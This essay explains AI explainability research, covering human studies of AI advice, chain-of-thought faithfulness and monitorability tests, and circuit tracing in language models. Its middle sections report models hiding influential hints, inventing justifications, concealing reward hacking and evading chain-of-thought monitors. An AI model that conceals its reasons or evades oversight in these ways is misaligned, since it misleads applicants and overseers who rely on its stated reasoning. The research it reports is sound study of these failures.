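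Suppose a loan officer and a system each give a yes or no answer and are equally accurate. When they disagree, each is right half the time. Following the system more often therefore won't make her more accurate unless she can tell when its advice is good. In 100 disagreements, she will be right about 50 times whether she follows the system 40 times or 60 times.

If the system is right in 70 of the 100 disagreements, giving in more often does help. Giving in 40 times at random makes her right about 46 times, and giving in 60 times makes her right about 54 times. Her results improve even though she has learned nothing about when to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team.

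A study can make explanations look more helpful by including only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the system's diagnosis was correct, so anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their accuracy, including an explanation that was merely persuasive.

### Doctors with a biased model

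Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how medical professionals respond to bad advice from AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI's predictions came with explanations for 226 participants and without them for 231. The researchers had deliberately biased the model behind some of the predictions.

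Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3% when they saw a biased model's predictions. The explanations, which marked parts of the image, did not prevent the drop. On these figures, the losses would outweigh the gains if more than about 28% of the advice were biased.

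This is stronger evidence than the apartment experiments because the participants knew the subject. We can't infer from it how a readable model would have performed, because a marked image doesn't show the doctor how the model used the marked area.

Even when an AI's advice is good, its explanations may add little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

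### Bankers and recruiters in Germany and Italy

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on discrimination in the summer of 2023, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a trust game or an adding task, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

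The professionals worked without AI, with a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account, or with a "fair" system that ignored both. Everyone who had AI support saw the same kind of explanation, plus and minus signs for each characteristic, calculated with LIME. The results therefore cannot show whether explanations made decisions better or worse.

Openly disclosing that a system discriminates may achieve little. The generic system's display could give a man two plus signs for his gender and a woman two minus signs. The researchers also told the professionals in the study that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were just as likely to follow it as the fair one.

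Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair system did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the work, concludes from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals often went against the advice of both systems. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system, whichever one they had, so the rules of the game gave them no financial reason to reject discriminatory advice. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

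### When a faithful explanation helps

The later apartment experiments suggest that timing and attention matter. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A bank could copy both measures by asking its loan officers for their own opinion first and flagging unusual applicants. But in these experiments, the measures only removed the harm from showing the formula.

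Warnings may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for invented diseases with the help of a biased AI. It concludes that such warnings make people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The Joint Research Centre's participants also received a warning, but theirs was about discrimination, and heeding it would have cost most of them money.

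The people who found the asthma error had advantages these participants lacked. They examined the whole model before anyone used it, they knew asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could change the model. A person who handles one case at a time may see the same curve and assume there is a good reason for it.

An explanation of an individual case is most useful if it names something the reader can check. A loan officer can look up a missed payment but not "a pattern in the spending data", even if both explanations are equally faithful to the model.

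None of these experiments tested explanations on the people whom the decisions affect. A loan applicant wants to know whether the lender treated her correctly, and does not have to decide how far to trust the system in general. Because she knows whether she paid her bills, where she has lived and what she earns, a faithful explanation could help her find a mistake that an experienced loan officer would miss.

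## The reasoning that language models write out

No one can understand a large language model by reading its parameters, but the model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences before it answers. A bank could give a model a loan application and get back a paragraph about the applicant's income, her address and her missed payment, followed by a refusal. Such a paragraph seems to provide what the European Commission wanted in 2018, which was for people to understand AI systems' actions, or at least the basis for them. Producing it also requires no separate explanation method such as SHAP.

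Many researchers treat the reasoning that language models write out as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built such text into their models or datasets, 244 presented it as a way to make models interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

### How a model writes its reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the network uses the user's prompt and everything it has written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The chain of thought is the text the model writes before its answer.

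This text works like scratch paper. The network can do only a limited amount of calculation per token, so writing down intermediate results helps it build on them. To apply the lender's formula, a model might write 25 for income, 6 for the address and 15 for the missed payment before combining them.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with introducing the technique of prompting models to write out their reasoning, and reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can be enough to improve results on complex problems. Newer "reasoning models" write out their reasoning without such a prompt. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, and they can write a long chain of thought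 before they respond.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process in two steps:

c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c the chain of thought, y the answer and M the model. The sign ~ means that the software draws the text from the model's probabilities. In the second step the model still has the whole prompt x as input, so something in the prompt can affect the answer without going through the chain of thought. An applicant's nationality could lower her chances even if the chain of thought discusses only her income.

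Her nationality could also affect the decision through the text, by leading the model to write at length about her missed payment and leave out her steady job. Every sentence would be true, and the text would have produced the refusal, but she would not learn why the model picked those facts.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. They changed the reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed too. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

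### The hint test

The usual test of whether the text reports what influenced an answer works like this:

1. Researchers ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They count how often the chain of thought in those cases mentions the hint.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) puts the third step as a rule. A case counts if

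ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ = y_hint

where ŷ₀ is the answer without the hint, ŷ₁ the answer with it, and y_hint the answer it suggests. A model that would have given the hinted answer anyway doesn't count, because nobody can tell whether the hint had any effect.

Suppose a language model approves 150 of a bank's 200 loan applications. The bank then adds the sentence "The branch manager would refuse this one" to every prompt, and the model refuses 60 of the 150 applications it had approved. The model's written reasoning mentions the manager in 15 of those 60 cases, or 25%. In the other 45, the applicant would read a list of reasons that omits the sentence that changed the decision.

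The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues altered prompts by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the right answers followed a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these changes systematically affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

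Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the same idea on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time on average, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. Young adds that texts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so looking thorough was no sign that an explanation was faithful.

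Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. Exame reports that the models often made up justifications for these answers, and Young reports that they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A made-up justification is worse than an omission because it gives the reader an argument for the wrong answer.

### Why the rates differ so much

Young ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the text acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of the difference. The type of hint mattered more:

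| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden-looking data in the prompt contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The sixth type, which moved the hinted answer to first place in the list, changed too few answers to compare.

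The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule most often and hints that involved social pressure least often. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found a similar pattern in a study of logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this carries over to lending, a model's written reasoning would probably include an instruction to break the law but might well omit a manager's known dislike of certain applicants.

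DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the language model that judged the texts counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgements.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Young's main judge, which looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint, gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, which first searched for key phrases, gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. If a model mentions the professor but then claims to have reached the same answer independently, its text would pass a search for phrases, even though it misleads the reader about why the model chose that answer.

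Some answers also change by chance. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, a researcher could have attributed all 16 changes to the hint. In the bank's example, suppose 20 of the 60 new refusals would have happened anyway. If the 15 texts that mention the manager are all among the other 40, the true rate is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

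Reasoning models seem to do better on the hint test than models without this training. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described the influence of hints much more reliably than every ordinary model they tested. They caution that their tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. A model might answer yes when asked whether Anna is a safer borrower than Ben, citing her income, and yes again when asked whether Ben is safer than Anna, citing his long stay at one address. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and the contradiction shows only when the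 two are compared. Reasoning models also did this, though less often.

### The part the customer sees

These rates are all for the chain of thought, but a company may show its customers only the final answer, which can contain much less. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

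Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a reply of a single letter would have followed the instruction and still counted as an omission. Either way, someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about the influence. A bank that kept the chains of thought could learn things about its decisions that would never appear in its letters to customers.

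### Faithful, complete or useful

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A few sentences, like any short account of a network, have to leave out most of the influences on its output. On their view, a text that correctly names a person's income and missed payment as influences is faithful as far as it goes, even if it omits a third.

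Researchers tested three fairly small models and found that at least 80% of the texts failed the hint test. They then replaced the failed texts with three dots and had the models answer again. In many of the tests, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one test it changed 60%, which means that the text had influenced those answers. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the text even if the text never mentions it.

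This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the model's decision, but it doesn't help an applicant much. If her nationality led the model to write only about her faults, deleting the text might well reverse the refusal, and the text would pass this test without revealing the discrimination.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many texts for each question. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 texts in close to 90% of cases, so it was evidently able to mention him. The models rarely mentioned the hints given as hidden-looking data or visual markers, however many texts were collected. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its texts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning him at least once in 16. A customer, who gets one text, would have a 13% chance of seeing him mentioned.

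The text has to meet a different need for a monitor, meaning a person or program that reads it to detect a particular kind of behaviour, such as cheating on a test. In an example from METR, a model receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" to a difficult problem it can't solve. The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is made up, so the text is unfaithful about where the calculation came from. But the text shows the whole calculation, so a monitor can see that the model is not solving the original problem.

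A model's written reasoning may correctly name an applicant's income and missed payment as influences on a decision, but it is useless to someone looking for discrimination if it omits the influence of her nationality.

### When the task needs the text

METR suspected that earlier studies had made the hints too easy. A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so it has no particular reason to mention the professor in its written reasoning. METR therefore wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty, some requiring several steps of calculation, and paired them with math problems that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, which are much harder to guess than one of four letters.

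METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have worked out the clue without writing out its reasoning. The text plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them, and METR could not rule out that it had misjudged those three. The text was much less reliable when the clue was easy.

METR then gave another language model the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. This detector correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly left 96.2% of the runs without one unflagged. It detected 99% of the easy clues, even though the chains of thought often did not acknowledge them.

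These rates are impressive, but most alarms would be false if hidden clues were rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 involve a hidden clue. The detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one alarm in five would be right. That is acceptable if someone investigates each alarm, but not if the company acts on the alarms alone.

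METR's tests were also artificial. It had to instruct the models strongly to use the clues, because they otherwise ignored many of them, and those instructions may have made the clues more likely to appear in the text. METR agrees with earlier researchers that a chain of thought shouldn't all be taken at face value. It expects complicated behaviour, such as planning a fraud, to be easy to detect in the text, but warns that simpler influences, such as a protected characteristic affecting how a model reviews a CV, may not show up at all.

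That exception covers much of what European law on explanations is meant to address. A lender's model can mark an applicant down because of her nationality without any planning. The reassuring results therefore apply mainly to the dangers that worry AI developers, and less to those a refused applicant faces.

Researchers call this usefulness monitorability, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test that measure it. The first changes the prompt and checks whether a monitor can infer from the text why the behaviour changed. The second uses problems with a known set of possible solutions, so that researchers can compare the text with a route the model must have taken. In the third, researchers know a property of the output in advance, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model relied on it. The paper also cites earlier work that found longer chains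 of thought generally easier to monitor. That fits METR's results, although in Young's comparison of 12 models, length did not predict how often the text acknowledged a hint.

### What developers reported in 2026

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to read a model's reasoning valuable but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI was still optimistic in its March 2026 post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, where it argued that a model with little control over its reasoning text is easier to oversee.

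Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the model's monitorability "has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, which is also less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

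OpenAI describes the model's own good behaviour as its main protection and monitoring as "an additional layer", and concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. It reaches this conclusion despite having every chain of thought its model produces and staff who specialise in reading them, which is far more than a bank's customer has.

The trend may continue. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), researchers measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text needed the chain of thought less, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over it. The researchers call both measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more capable models to be harder to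 monitor this way. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI has also changed its models' design so that they can calculate for longer before each token, which may leave less of their reasoning in the written text.

More text does not always help the monitor either. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. One possible reason is that the chain of thought contained plausible justifications for the violations. People in the experiments on explanations also accepted bad advice more readily when it came with reasons.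 In other tests Exame mentions, reading the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone had not.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdict. If it did, the model might simply learn to write whatever earned a favorable verdict. The method has not yet been shown to work on the largest commercial models.

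### What a reader may conclude

An applicant who receives a model's stated reasons can dispute any factual error in them, whether or not that error decided her case. She can also check any calculation. If the model could not have done the task without writing out its working, the working probably shows how it reached the result.

An improper reason in the text, such as her nationality, justifies a complaint. A model can mention something that made no difference to its answer, so the text isn't proof that her nationality affected the decision, but the bank would have to explain why the model mentioned it.

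The absence of an improper reason is much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that nationality counted against her, and that the text mentions such an influence 25% of the time when it exists and never when it doesn't. If the text does not mention nationality, the chance falls only to about 16%. If the text mentioned 90% of such influences, the chance would fall to about 2%. She cannot know which kind of model the bank uses, and the published rates come from tests with planted hints rather than prejudice.

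An official investigating her complaint should ask for the complete prompt and the chain of thought that the bank stored at the time, if it stored one. If the official asked the system afterwards why it refused her, it would write a new text that might have little to do with the original decision. Researchers have found a model misdescribing even how it added two numbers. The prompt may reveal more than the chain of thought, because it would show a sentence like the branch manager's even if the model's text did not.

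The official can also test the model by changing only the nationality in 1,000 applications, as a regulator would change addresses to test whether a model uses them. If 60 approvals become refusals and 20 refusals become approvals, refusals rise by 40. With a language model, she would have to run the unchanged applications twice as well, since some decisions vary by chance. If about as many decisions change in each direction between those two runs, the 40 extra refusals are strong evidence of discrimination, even if the model's written reasoning never mentions nationality.

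## Tracing the computation inside a language model

The model that misdescribed its own addition was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Researchers could tell its account was wrong because they had measured what happened inside the network while it calculated. Anthropic published the work in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

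### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. The others process the information at each token, using large numbers of units called neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers think a single neuron responds to several concepts partly because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose two neurons have to represent three facts about loan applicants. A missed payment activates the first neuron, a recent move activates the second, and a bankruptcy activates both. This works as long as few applicants have both missed a payment and moved, since that combination also activates both neurons. But someone who looks only at the first neuron cannot tell a missed payment from a bankruptcy.

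### A replacement with readable parts

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. They call its units features. Training minimises

Σ (error in imitating each layer's output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term makes the features reproduce what the neurons compute, the second keeps most features inactive at any moment, and λ sets the balance between them. When only a few features are active, each is more likely to stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

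Each feature takes its input from one layer but can contribute to all later ones, which shortens the chains a person has to follow. In one example, the average chain had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for a version whose features each contributed to only one layer. The drawback is that the original network may use the longer chain.

The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues found that their best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The figure might be higher on ordinary text, because they left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. But the features imitated Claude 3.5 Haiku less closely, with about twice the error.

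### From features to a graph

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model. They add the difference between the features' output and the original model's as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the tokens it draws information from. The corrected model then produces exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features work the way the neurons do, because the researchers' corrections guarantee it.

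They can now calculate how much each feature s contributes to a later feature t:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) measures how active feature s is, and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. The contributions to t add up like the points in the lender's formula. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the next token.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes those with little influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers sort them by hand into groups with similar meanings.

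The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing the features' activity in the original model. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an erasure test, but it changes an intermediate step that isn't in the prompt.

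### 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains several parallel paths. Some estimate the size of the sum, with different degrees of precision, and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another deals only with the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

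Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95, and its reply described the method children learn at school. A graph of the answer in this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

| What the model wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|
| Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15 | Last digits 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| Carry the 1 | No such step |
| Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92 |
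| The result is 95 | A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The model's explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, but it is only partly faithful. The model did use the last digits, yet a reader would get the wrong idea of how it calculates. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations and learned to add through a separate process. The same could happen with credit decisions, because people have written a great deal about why banks refuse loans.

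The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of individual groups of features. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. The school method would also give 98 if the 6 became a 9, so this result does not rule it out. The features for sums near 92 stayed mostly active, which is better evidence against the school method. That method carries from the ones to the tens, so disturbing the ones should have disturbed the tens too.

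Reversing the features for a last digit of 9 produced a less neat result, 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such numbers.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The features therefore seem to be part of a general method of adding, which makes it less likely that the researchers imagined a pattern in one graph.

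### Steps the model did not report

Attribution graphs can also show where a chain of thought came from. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423 and told it that someone had calculated the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by five. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written calculation consistently ended at those instead. The hint test can reveal that a hint changed an answer, and the graph can show how.

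In another case, researchers had trained a model to exploit known faults in the programs that score answers during training, and to keep quiet about it. One fault was giving higher scores to poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these faults was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one when the same 100 texts were not laid out as conversations. Suppressing the group of related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which an official investigating a bank would not.

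A medical example is closer to the decisions that people want explained. The model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. It had to suggest one other symptom to ask about, and it chose disturbed vision. The graph led from her pregnancy and blood pressure to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt did not name, and from there to disturbed vision. When researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

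A doctor could use such a graph to check whether the model had considered the right disease for the right reasons. But in the graph for a man with suspected heart trouble, the features for one of the two candidate diagnoses received only weak input from any of his symptoms, so the doctor would learn that the model had considered this diagnosis but not why.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even the graphs for those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

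The most serious omission is that the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they do not show why the model drew on one part of the prompt rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked option B as correct, but not how it had recognised that 1945 was the right year. An applicant's nationality could similarly influence a model's attention without appearing in the graph.

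Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled text were errors, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also show only active features, although a decision may depend on a feature that something else has switched off.

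The graphs may also be inaccurate in what they show. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually changing a feature. That is much higher than the figure of about 0.26 reported for SHAP inside a language model, though the two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse for later ones. In many tests, the researchers changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where this had the greatest effect, which made the tests more likely to succeed.

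The work is slow as well. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, graphs for 1,000 refused loan applications would take one person almost two years of full-time work, and at the reported success rate about 750 of the graphs would yield no satisfying insight. Real applications are longer than these prompts, so both figures would probably be higher.

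### Reading words from inside the model

Anthropic's researchers have since developed a quicker method. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure which words the network's internal activity makes it more likely to write, now or later. They call this the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it uses

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer. The fraction is a gradient, as in many saliency maps, but the researchers average it over 1,000 texts. They can then multiply J by the numbers from any new prompt and convert the result into a ranked list of words. This takes one short calculation per layer, so a company could apply it to every decision.

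When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

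The lens also revealed the steps of a longer calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order. A model that wrote out these three results would be describing real steps in its computation. It could still misdescribe how it added 4 and 17, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining how it added 36 and 59.

The activity the lens can read accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's internal numbers, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues compare this activity to the "global workspace" in a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

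The researchers' most interesting result for explanations comes from eight passages whose language was never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the model's activity for "Spanish" with its activity for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

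The information behind the model's report was therefore separate from the information that guided its writing. This could help explain the addition case if the model adds small numbers using a routine that its reports cannot draw on, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment does show that even a model with no tendency to mislead could give a false account of its own behaviour.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. It also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. A list containing "foreign", "income" and "risk" would not reveal whether a model had counted an applicant's nationality against her or treated it as irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging cases that need a closer look. They do not claim that monitoring this activity is enough, since well-practised bad behaviour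 might occur without it.

### Who has checked the results

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, whose parameters are not public, so outsiders can test the methods only on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing attribution graphs of models that anyone can download. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a case that researchers already understood, which is a sensible choice because the graph can be compared with a known answer.

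Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later published further replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. The contributors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, so the method had spread beyond one company, though its inventors were still involved.

Researchers have had less time to check the 2026 paper. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory that inspired the paper. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the paper changed partly in response to questions they raised over several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher. Their criticism is valuable, but it is closer to peer review than to independent replication.

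### Is the research worth a large investment?

Anthropic describes interpretability as one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward" investments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that AI may become extremely powerful within a few years and that people need to understand it before then. He urged other companies to put more resources into the problem. He also pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of some uses, such as mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Anthropic would gain from selling models for such uses.

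In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott question whether anyone can reduce such a huge network to an account short enough for a person to grasp. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with features from a related method. A simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity recognised harmful requests better than one that used the features, and the team made this line of research a lower priority.

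Some of Ameisen and colleagues' own results support the sceptics. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because the replacement model had split "during” into many narrower features. Larger replacement models imitate the original better but seem to split concepts even further, so improving accuracy can make the graphs harder to read. People also mislabel features. The researchers could check addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had made numerous mistakes when they relied on text samples alone.

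Like feature scores, a method that works on a quarter of prompts can still point to faults worth testing, which is a good reason to fund more research. But it cannot certify that a model is free of a fault, because the fault may appear only on the other three quarters. The sceptics' case is strongest against promises of such certification, and the published results give little reason to expect it soon.

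### Evidence for an official or an applicant

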